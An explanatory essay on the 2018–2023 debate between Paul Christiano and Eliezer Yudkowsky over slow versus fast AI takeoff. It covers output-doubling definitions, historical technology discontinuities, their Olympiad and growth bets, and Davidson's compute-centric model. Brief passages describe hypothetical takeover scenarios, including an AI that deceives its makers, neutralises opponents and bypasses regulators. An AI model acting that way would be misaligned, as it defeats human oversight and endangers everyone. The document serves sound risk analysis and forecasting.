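# The Slow versus Fast AI Takeoff Debate, 2018 to 2023

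## What did slow and fast takeoff mean, and why did Christiano expect a slow one?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited influence on the world to overwhelming influence. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI debated what that period would look like. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected several years in which increasingly useful systems visibly transformed the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to have modest effects until some system crossed a threshold and overpowered everyone within a very short time. Both assumed that AI would become far more capable than humans, and both thought this could end in catastrophe.

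### Three questions and two vocabularies

Much of the debate concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. People who disagreed about AGI takeoff were often answering different questions: when powerful AI will arrive ("timelines"), how fast the world will change once takeoff begins, and whether progress will jump away from its past trend (a "discontinuity").

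Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. AGI could arrive in 2090 and transform the world in a week, or arrive in 2030 after a decade of accelerating growth. Change can also be very fast without breaking from trend. If AI speeds up AI research, each step may come only slightly sooner than the last, and the whole sequence may still take only months. A chess program twenty years ahead of its trend would be a large discontinuity, but it wouldn't change the economy.

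The older definitions of slow and fast takeoff were based on calendar time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. As the research group AI Impacts summarised his scale in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

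In *Takeoff Speeds* (February 2018), Christiano instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without a complete four-year doubling before it. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise any four years containing that doubling would count and every takeoff would be slow. Christiano also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

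For world output to double in *n* years, it must grow by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. That is about 9 percent for an eight-year doubling, 19 percent for four years, 41 percent for two and 100 percent for one. At 3 percent, roughly the pace of recent decades, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at about six times the recent rate, and it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. His test also classes as fast some takeoffs that most people would call gradual. If growth runs at 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent in successive years and then reaches 100 percent, output rises by only 94 percent over the first four years, just short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires.

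### Why "slow" meant sooner

Christiano thought the two camps mostly agreed about the world after superintelligence and disagreed about the world just before it. On the fast view as he described it, economic growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between. On his own view, AI that can produce growth of perhaps 50 percent a year arrives some years before AI that can produce 100 percent. He wrote that superintelligence will therefore emerge "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". For any given arrival date of superintelligence, a slow takeoff means that AI matters more and earlier.

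Yudkowsky disliked this framing. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on the essay followed by a conversation, he replied that nobody can hold that date fixed, because people's estimates of the date and of takeoff speed depend on the same beliefs about how intelligence scales. He noted that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future.

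The word "slow" also caused confusion. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, recalled having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. Raemon weakly expected it to take less, because in a smooth takeoff people put AI to work on AI development early, which brings the end point closer, while in a sharp one they do so only towards the end. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. Economists use "slow" in another sense. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, an essay on AI and growth, includes a guess that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly growth. In an economy growing at 2 percent, that would cut the doubling time from 35 years to 28, which would not count as a takeoff at all by Christiano's standard.

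### Objections to measuring takeoff by output

Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage, but several critics doubted this. One problem, described in *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, is that the part of the economy driven by AI can grow steadily for years while total output barely moves. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 units and the AI part quadruples every year. When the AI part reaches 50, total output is 150, and over the next year it doubles to 300. Four years before that doubling began, the AI part was about 0.2 units and total output was just over 100. Output grew by only half in those four years instead of doubling, so this counts as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at the same exponential rate throughout.

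Falling prices also make measured output a poor guide to how powerful technology has become. If half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs 55 percent of what it did. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50 percent. Measured output would differ little between the two cases, though the second involves far more powerful technology.

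Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, raised a more basic objection. He argued that people should care about the point of no return, after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Economic growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's capabilities, but perhaps from different capabilities and after different delays, so they need not happen at the same time. As a historical parallel, he pointed out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, yet world output stayed close to its old trend until about 1850.

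Kokotajlo also described takeoffs that the test would misclassify. In one, firms need years to deploy robots and self-driving cars, while an AI that deceives its makers needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Profitable AI is widespread and the public is already alarmed, but growth jumps straight from 3 percent to 300 percent. In another, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It takes control quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy immediately, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

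Christiano was not persuaded. He answered that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions appeared. His answer shows a weakness of the test, which is that its result depends on adoption. A "fast" result might come from a leap in AI or from regulators and managers who kept good AI out of use. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his colonial parallel has limits, but his point does not depend on it. Output tracks how people use AI, so it may be a poor guide to the danger if the danger depends on what AI can do.

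### The case for slow takeoff

Christiano based the essay on two premises. The first is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, because a worse version is easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse AI would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. If both hold, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Christiano thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

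Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it establishes little on its own because "before" could mean five years or, as Yudkowsky complained, five days. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Even if both are true, they don't explain why the lesser systems would come years earlier.

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff by considering investors' incentives. If a project can raise $*X* to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $*X*/2 to train an AGI that would merely transform it. The backers would have earned six months of "absurd profits". For example, if $20 billion buys the first system in January, $10 billion should have bought a very lucrative one the previous July. Halving the sum for each earlier six months leads back, after two years, to a system trained for $1.25 billion. A jump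 from modest to overwhelming AI would mean that investors had passed up a fortune at every one of these steps.

The argument assumes that half the money buys a good share of the capability, that investors can see this in advance, and that customers and regulators let the product earn enough to justify its cost within six months. Yudkowsky accepted that a more primitive version should make money if capability, intelligence and the surrounding world all change smoothly, but he disputed that condition.

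In 2018 AI Impacts gave a more careful version of the economic reasoning in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. If guns fired at 100 metres per second and would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would cost so much more. By this reasoning, progress should be smoother in what people directly care about than in technical measures. AI Impacts presented the argument as theory and did not know how well the evidence supported it. The argument also allows for a sudden leap in raw capability at a very high price, which a government might gladly pay.

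Much of the rest of *Takeoff Speeds* answers particular reasons to expect a jump, each time by arguing that an intermediate system with intermediate effects would come between the weak system and the strong one.

- Perhaps AGI needs a "secret sauce", one missing insight. Christiano replied that this pattern is uncommon in the history of technology and that AI applications had so far depended rather little on key insights.
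- Perhaps AI becomes far more useful once it is universal, meaning able to learn anything given enough time. If universality is so valuable, he answered, designers will sacrifice cost and speed to get it early, and the first universal systems will be weak.
- Perhaps powerful AI will spread much faster than today's AI. Then there should also be AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy.

Christiano gave similar replies to the argument from self-improving AI and to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which he considered the best argument for a fast takeoff. He said only that he did not yet follow the argument that understanding might suddenly "click".

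Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, was moderately confident in his view. He gave fast takeoff, as he had defined it, about a 30 percent chance, and the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined a 10 to 20 percent chance. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reported Christiano's estimate for fast takeoff as about one third.

### How often does technology jump?

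Christiano's appeal to history invites a check, and AI Impacts spent several years on one. The group measured a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it was worth. Take a metric that gains 1 unit a year and then jumps by 100 units at a stroke. That is a 100-year discontinuity. When time passes between two data points, the formula is

*size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed.*

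In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been gaining 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the calculation uses the growth rate, so if a metric doubles every ten years, a sudden eightfold rise equals 30 years of progress.

By the time of its 2018 page, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, and it called the base rate extremely low. It excluded metrics that go from zero to something, since every invention is infinitely far ahead of trend when the first unit exists. It then considered eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception. One was that developers can copy a finished AGI cheaply, so huge numbers could appear almost overnight. AI Impacts answered that the same is true of all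 software, and that a new audio player causes no upheaval because it replaces one that was slightly worse. Another argument was that a machine able to match humans at every part of a job will by then be far better at some parts, as a self-driving car might be at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people usually combine new machines with human work long before the machines can do the whole job. It found none of the eleven arguments convincing but still called the question open.

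A later and much larger study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in April 2020), covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. Many of these jumps came in patchy data, where a hundred-year departure from the best-fitting line is not very surprising. The researchers therefore also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Twelve of the 38 trends had a robust jump of more than a hundred years, and ten events account for all of these.

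| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
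| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined the causes of these jumps, several of which depended on a threshold. Aeroplanes had grown steadily faster since 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. When they reached that range in 1919, years of gains in speed showed up at once in the transatlantic speed record. A ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed trend, and an observer who had followed rockets separately could have predicted the jump. Nuclear weapons combined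 newly discovered physics, a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material, and a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet Grace found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

Other entries, such as the *Great Eastern*, mattered much less. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. This fits the theory about guns and prices. Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in the 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 in the other 22. Several celebrated inventions, including penicillin and Whitney's cotton gin, produced no robust jump in the metrics the group tried.

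The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The ship was 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume linear or exponential progress. But British warships of the period had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and against that curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. The choice of trend can even make a jump disappear. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter who defended the view that nuclear weapons arrived suddenly complained that people who try to explain such breaks away pick the metric and the time window to suit a story.

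AI Impacts also applied Christiano's test to history, using estimates of gross world product (GWP), the world's total yearly output. It looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. It found two apparent cases, both around the beginnings of agriculture. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, most likely with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. Christiano had described his threshold as beyond any plausible precedent, and he conceded the error when a reader showed him the result. He suspected that better data would show the early accelerations to be more gradual, which is reasonable because such figures rest on population estimates and an assumption that output per person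 hardly changed.

### What the base rate is worth

The researchers collected trends by searching for likely jumps and offering a bounty for good suggestions from others, so the frequencies are a loose upper limit on how often technology in general behaves this way, though short records may hide jumps in some trends. Given these frequencies, the burden of proof is still on anyone who expects a leap at AGI without a particular reason.

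The size of the burden depends on which figure one uses. A given trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large robust jump, but such jumps supplied on average 14 percent of all the progress in a trend. The second figure is more relevant to whether a particular level of AI ability, such as AGI, will arrive in a leap or by steps, and it is far from negligible. Grace came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had previously believed. She also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had changed pace sharply, and that in 14 of those 15 a change of pace coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

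These numbers cannot be converted into a probability of fast takeoff. Nuclear weapons made a robust jump of about 7,000 years without doubling world output in a year, and a feedback loop in AI research could cause a fast takeoff without a jump in any single metric. Grace also reported only two AI trends, the playing strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, and neither contained a jump of even ten years.

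## Why did Yudkowsky expect a sudden jump, and what did the two sides bet on?

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in a series of online conversations with several other researchers. They looked for cruxes, meaning points on which a change of mind would change a person's conclusion, and for bets that would show whose view led to better predictions. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

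### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff assumed that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect as the best one. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that a system can contain 19 of the 20 insights behind its successor and still achieve almost nothing. For example, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example was the chimpanzee, which he estimated has at least 95 percent of the brain technology of a human but far less than a tenth of the impact on the planet.

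Christiano had answered this in his original essay. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness, so a small change could, by chance, make them much more useful. AI developers aim at usefulness directly and will pick up partial gains along the way.

Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might develop differently but doesn't show that it will. Early humans evolved under pressure to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and much the same brains later built nuclear plants. Natural selection had time to add only a limited number of genes after humans split from chimpanzees. He inferred that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across a similar one. He conceded that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a shallower kind of generality, and that progress on systems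 like it might be smoother. But he saw no reason to assume that shallow systems would have four years to transform the economy before someone built a deeper one.

The comparison depends on what changed between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, discussed this later that September. Christiano thought the difference was mostly brain size, or a continuation of changes already under way in primates. He argued that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals, and that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds. Yudkowsky pointed to elephants, whose brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. He argued that if size were enough, large animals should have become intelligent long ago, so hominids must have had better algorithms.

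Cotra objected that the improvement in brains between dinosaurs and humans could have come before our line split from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not strictly require a major innovation after the split, though he still expected many changes in brain circuitry. This concession weakens his best example. If humans are mostly scaled-up chimpanzees, a modest change can still have enormous effects, but developers who scale up an AI in stages could use and sell each intermediate version.

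Yudkowsky doubted that intermediate versions of AI would be worth much. In November, he and Christiano discussed an imaginary investor in fast animals, who would have kept backing cheetahs until very late because humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth even a thousand years ago. By this analogy, general intelligence becomes valuable only when there is a great deal of it. Christiano objected that AI doesn't have to be the best robot to be valuable, because it can help people design better robots. Evolution has no parallel to this, since early humans didn't help natural selection improve the cheetah. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could replace the designers, the world would have ended or be about to end.

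### The reactor threshold

Much therefore depends on what happens when AI begins to improve AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject in 2008, used "FOOM" for a very rapid version that takes hours to months. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to nuclear reactors.

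In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. After *n* generations, the starting number has been multiplied by *k*ⁿ. Suppose a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and runs for 5,000 generations.

- At *k* = 0.999, about 7 neutrons are left.
- At *k* = 1.001, there are about 148,000.

The factors differ by only 0.2 percent, but after 10,000 generations the first reaction has died out and the second has reached about 22 million neutrons. If AI research behaves like this, self-improvement will die out if each advance leads to slightly less than one further advance, and accelerate if it leads to slightly more.

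The analogy shows that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, but it doesn't show that the effect will be fast. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if each round of AI improvement took a week, a doubling at the same factor would take 13 years. A fast takeoff needs a factor well above 1 or very short rounds, and either would need a separate argument.

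Christiano objected that human researchers already improve AI every year, well before AI contributes to the process. He thought AI would take over this work when it was about as fast at it as humans. If AI's output had been doubling every year until then, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into a single year, so his account also ends in an explosion. But he saw no reason why AI would overtake people only when it could double its capability in ten seconds.

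Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for the comparison to mean much. Cotra suggested a clearer way to frame the disagreement by asking how long a given AI would need to FOOM without human help. Christiano guessed that this time was falling smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and the slower systems would have transformed the world long before then. Yudkowsky expected the answer to be "never" for every system below some threshold, and then to drop straight to a fairly short time. Both agreed that GPT-3 would not FOOM however long it ran.

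Christiano did think a hard takeoff was very likely in one case, where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

### Crowded and neglected fields

Christiano expected any technology close to transforming the world to attract so much money and talent that nobody could leap far ahead. Yudkowsky thought this described unusually orderly industries such as chipmaking. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes on the edge of much larger fields. He thought somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the right path to AGI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

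Yudkowsky and Christiano both drew on AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs had ended up five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. He then recalculated using Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. DeepMind's strongest version was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. At that rate, DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted some years for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, and settled on about ten.

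A ten-year jump counts as a discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. Yudkowsky took it as a sign of how AI develops, and recalled that nobody in the field had announced a year beforehand that AI would soon beat the best Go players. Christiano attributed the jump to neglect of the problem. Individual programmers and small teams had set the earlier trend, until a large laboratory brought far more engineers and computing power. His explanation fits the facts well, but it supports his case only if no comparable neglect remains on the path to AGI.

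A second case, raised on 3 November 2021, was EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky suggested that this was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". But MuZero also played better, and the independent researcher Gwern estimated that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as many frames to reach the same performance. Christiano guessed that the two previous annual improvements had been about fourfold and twofold, which would make another fourfold gain unremarkable. DeepMind then published similar results, so it had not fallen behind the outside researchers.

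Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", meaning the episode was some evidence for Christiano's view. He added that most weeks look smooth even in a world of sudden jumps, so he would expect to lose small points regularly and win back larger ones every year or two. This describes his view fairly, but it means a single case can hardly count against it.

In the exchange, Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from mainstream research, with more work behind it than language models had in 2021. A major application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. Firms have since spent large sums on language models, which supports him on this point if AGI comes out of that line of work.

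### Regulation

Yudkowsky also expected little of AI's usefulness to show up in measured economic output, even if AI improved gradually. He noted that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the wait. Flawless translation software would not lead countries to open their borders, and a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations has almost no economic value. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI could bypass regulators altogether.

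Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky's usual examples, housing and medicine, were the wrong places to look. Chip factories, solar panels, robots and data centres face fewer barriers than those industries, and Christiano thought it unlikely that the whole world would refuse to build them. He expected computer hardware and software, including the research behind them, to make up 10 to 20 percent of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky granted that if AI sped up the whole cycle of chip manufacturing, this would contribute more to a FOOM than he usually supposed.

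If Yudkowsky is right about regulators, years of ordinary growth are not evidence for or against a sudden jump in the technology itself. This disagreement therefore left the two sides without the most obvious way to test their other disagreements.

### The search for a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries and the revenue from coding tools. Yudkowsky rarely had a different number to offer, because both men forecast the next few years mostly by extending existing trends. Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about the final stage, when he would have little time left to collect his winnings. Christiano said "you don't get to win until doom" about a possible bet on 10 percent growth.

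Yudkowsky expected some trends to break sharply upward before then, but he could not say which, and he admitted that he could not have picked out Go in 2015. He would have needed to bet on a portfolio of trends, and he and Christiano never agreed on terms for such a bet. He also predicted that AI would go from weak to superhuman performance faster in each new field, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano expected such transitions to take years rather than decades, so this prediction did not clearly distinguish their views either.

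### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano found a question to which they gave different probabilities. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which has six problems worth seven points each. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025, under the same time limits as the contestants. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

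They measured the stakes in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that each had given to what happened. With the forecasts taken as exactly 8 and 16 percent, the score in Yudkowsky's favour if an AI won gold was

*log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit,*

and the score in Christiano's favour if none did was

*log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit,*

or about an eighth. Christiano stood to gain so little because Yudkowsky also thought a gold unlikely.

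On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. The company said its experimental language model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced its own gold-medal score two days later. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

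Under the scoring they had agreed, Yudkowsky earned one bit. Christiano had suggested that anyone who trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, but withdrew this advice because neither had thought hard about the question. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold's prediction market about the forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled and hoped they would write it up. No joint verdict seems to have followed.

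The contest itself may have revealed little. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues this from difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because they had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

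This criticism concerns how much AI had improved in the months before the contest. It doesn't take away Yudkowsky's bit, since the forecast dates from 2021, when both men thought a gold by 2025 was unlikely. But luck played a part. Christiano had warned that a gold might come in a year when the problems happened to suit machines, so he was more confident about the hardest problem, which AI did not solve in 2025.

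The bet mainly tested how fast AI would progress, since a fast but steady climb would have produced a gold by 2025, while a sudden leap in 2026 would have come too late. Progress just before the gold looks fairly gradual, as Google's systems had earned 28 points in 2024, though with more specialised methods and more time. Christiano did think the result would be some evidence about abruptness. He said a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. He also said he would change his mind less if AI won in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. A bet on the size of the largest single-year improvement would have tested abruptness better.

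### Growth and Nvidia

Christiano also proposed a bet on growth. He gave a 25 percent chance that before 2045 the world economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year in real terms for four consecutive years, clearly because of automation and not something like recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10 percent growth raise output by 46 percent, so this condition is easier to meet than a four-year doubling. Yudkowsky would have won if growth jumped without such a run, or if it became clear that no time remained for one. Christiano admitted that this made it very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 unless the world ended.

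Christiano put world growth at 3 to 4 percent a year when they discussed the subject in 2021, and it has stayed far below 10 percent since. This barely favours either of them, because Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end, and Christiano's offer left a 75 percent chance that the fast years would not come by 2045.

Christiano's prediction about the chipmaker Nvidia was easier to check. Yudkowsky had asked how Nvidia could charge a markup that Christiano estimated at tenfold if competition closes gaps as reliably as Christiano believed. Christiano replied that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much in the past and would not last. He predicted that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, although he had lost a similar bet over the previous year. Nvidia instead became the world's most valuable company in 2024. One company's share price is weak evidence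 about takeoff, but the forecast followed from Christiano's belief that rivals catch up quickly when enough money is at stake, and Nvidia's rivals did not.

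## How did Davidson turn the argument into a model?

Christiano's argument did not specify how long before an overwhelming AI the slightly worse one would arrive. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), accepted the argument as a case for continuous progress, but pointed out that AI could improve without any jump and still go from modest to transformative within a month. He built an economic model to estimate the speed. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) reported a median takeoff of about three years.

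### What the model measures

Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything people could do remotely or with their brains, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. The world pays roughly $50 trillion a year for labour, so the starting point is AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to output.

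"Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The measure therefore tracks what AI could do, whether or not regulators and managers allow it, and it avoids a weakness of Christiano's output-doubling test, which depends on adoption. The 20 percent figure is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought AI might reach 5 percent through one success such as self-driving cars, and that at 50 percent the world might already be changing beyond recognition.

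One objection is that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700 without an economic explosion. Davidson answered that the pace matters. Automating 90 percent of tasks should raise output per person at least tenfold. That is growth of about 1 percent a year if it takes 300 years, but more than 20 percent a year if it takes ten. He accepted that measuring the share of tasks AI can do would be very hard.

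### Effective compute and the gap

The model ranks AI systems by the effective compute that developers need to train them:

*effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms.*

If a developer doubles its spending, buys chips that do 1.5 times as many calculations per dollar, and uses algorithms that need half as many calculations for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

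Davidson took his estimate of the computation needed to train AGI from an earlier report by Cotra, which used comparisons with brains and evolution. His central value was 10³⁶ calculations using 2020 algorithms, about 300 billion times as many as in the largest training run as of mid-2022. He considered this figure highly uncertain.

The effective compute gap is the ratio between that requirement and the requirement for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four factors of ten, and he thought anything from one factor to eight was plausible. He drew on several kinds of weak evidence:

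- OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which suggests about five factors of ten.
- People with 10 percent larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. Stretching this relationship far beyond the human range suggests a gap of only one or two factors.
- If AI can learn some jobs from tasks that last seconds but must practise others over months, the gap could exceed five factors.
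- Firms find it hard to automate part of a job without reorganising the rest. AI that can readily do a fifth of the work may therefore be nearly good enough to do all of it, which points to a smaller gap.

Between the two end points, the model assumes that each further factor of ten makes more tasks automatable than the last.

### How automation speeds up the crossing

A toy example shows why feedback matters. Suppose the gap is 10,000, or four factors of ten. If effective compute grows by one factor a year, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI helps with research and the yearly rate rises from 1 factor to 1.5 and then to 2, developers cover 2.5 factors in the first two years and the remaining 1.5 in the next nine months, for a total of 2.75 years.

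In Davidson's model, investors and governments "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. Worldwide spending on chips then doubles about every three years, and the share of chips that goes to the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. Spending on hardware and software research also grows faster. Davidson's rough calculation with human effort alone gave progress of about half an order of magnitude a year, which would take eight years to cross the gap. The full model includes more obstacles and gives 12 years without help from AI, and five years with that help in the central case.

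The help comes through two feedback loops. Better algorithms and chips allow larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more research tasks. They also let developers run more copies of the AI on tasks it can already do. In a simplified version of the model, the input to software research is

*L^(1−f) × C^f,*

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the share of tasks AI does. When *f* is 0, only people matter. When *f* is 1, twice the compute means twice the research. *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full-length text, estimates that AI would add more to the growth of research than increased human effort does once *f* reaches about a quarter, or somewhat more if bottlenecks are severe.

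The full model includes such bottlenecks. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and output doubles. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half would raise output further, but in Davidson's central case only to four times its original level, because the tasks people still do limit the total. Automating a share *f* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−*f*) and 1/(1−*f*)³. The multiplier is 1.25 to 2 at 20 percent automation and 4 to 64 at 75 percent.

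Equipment is another limit. Davidson guessed that an unlimited number of AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold. The computing power available for experiments limits software research in the same way.

### When software can accelerate by itself

Chips take time to make, but developers can install a better algorithm on every existing chip at once. The most rapid scenarios therefore depend on the returns to software research, which Davidson wrote as

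*growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research effort.*

Each time the total research ever done doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles *r* times. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling that efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates without new hardware if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

For example, suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research. The next doubling needs twice as much work. With *r* at 1.25, there are now about 2,380 researchers, who finish in 0.84 years. With *r* at 0.8 there are only 1,740, and they need 1.15 years.

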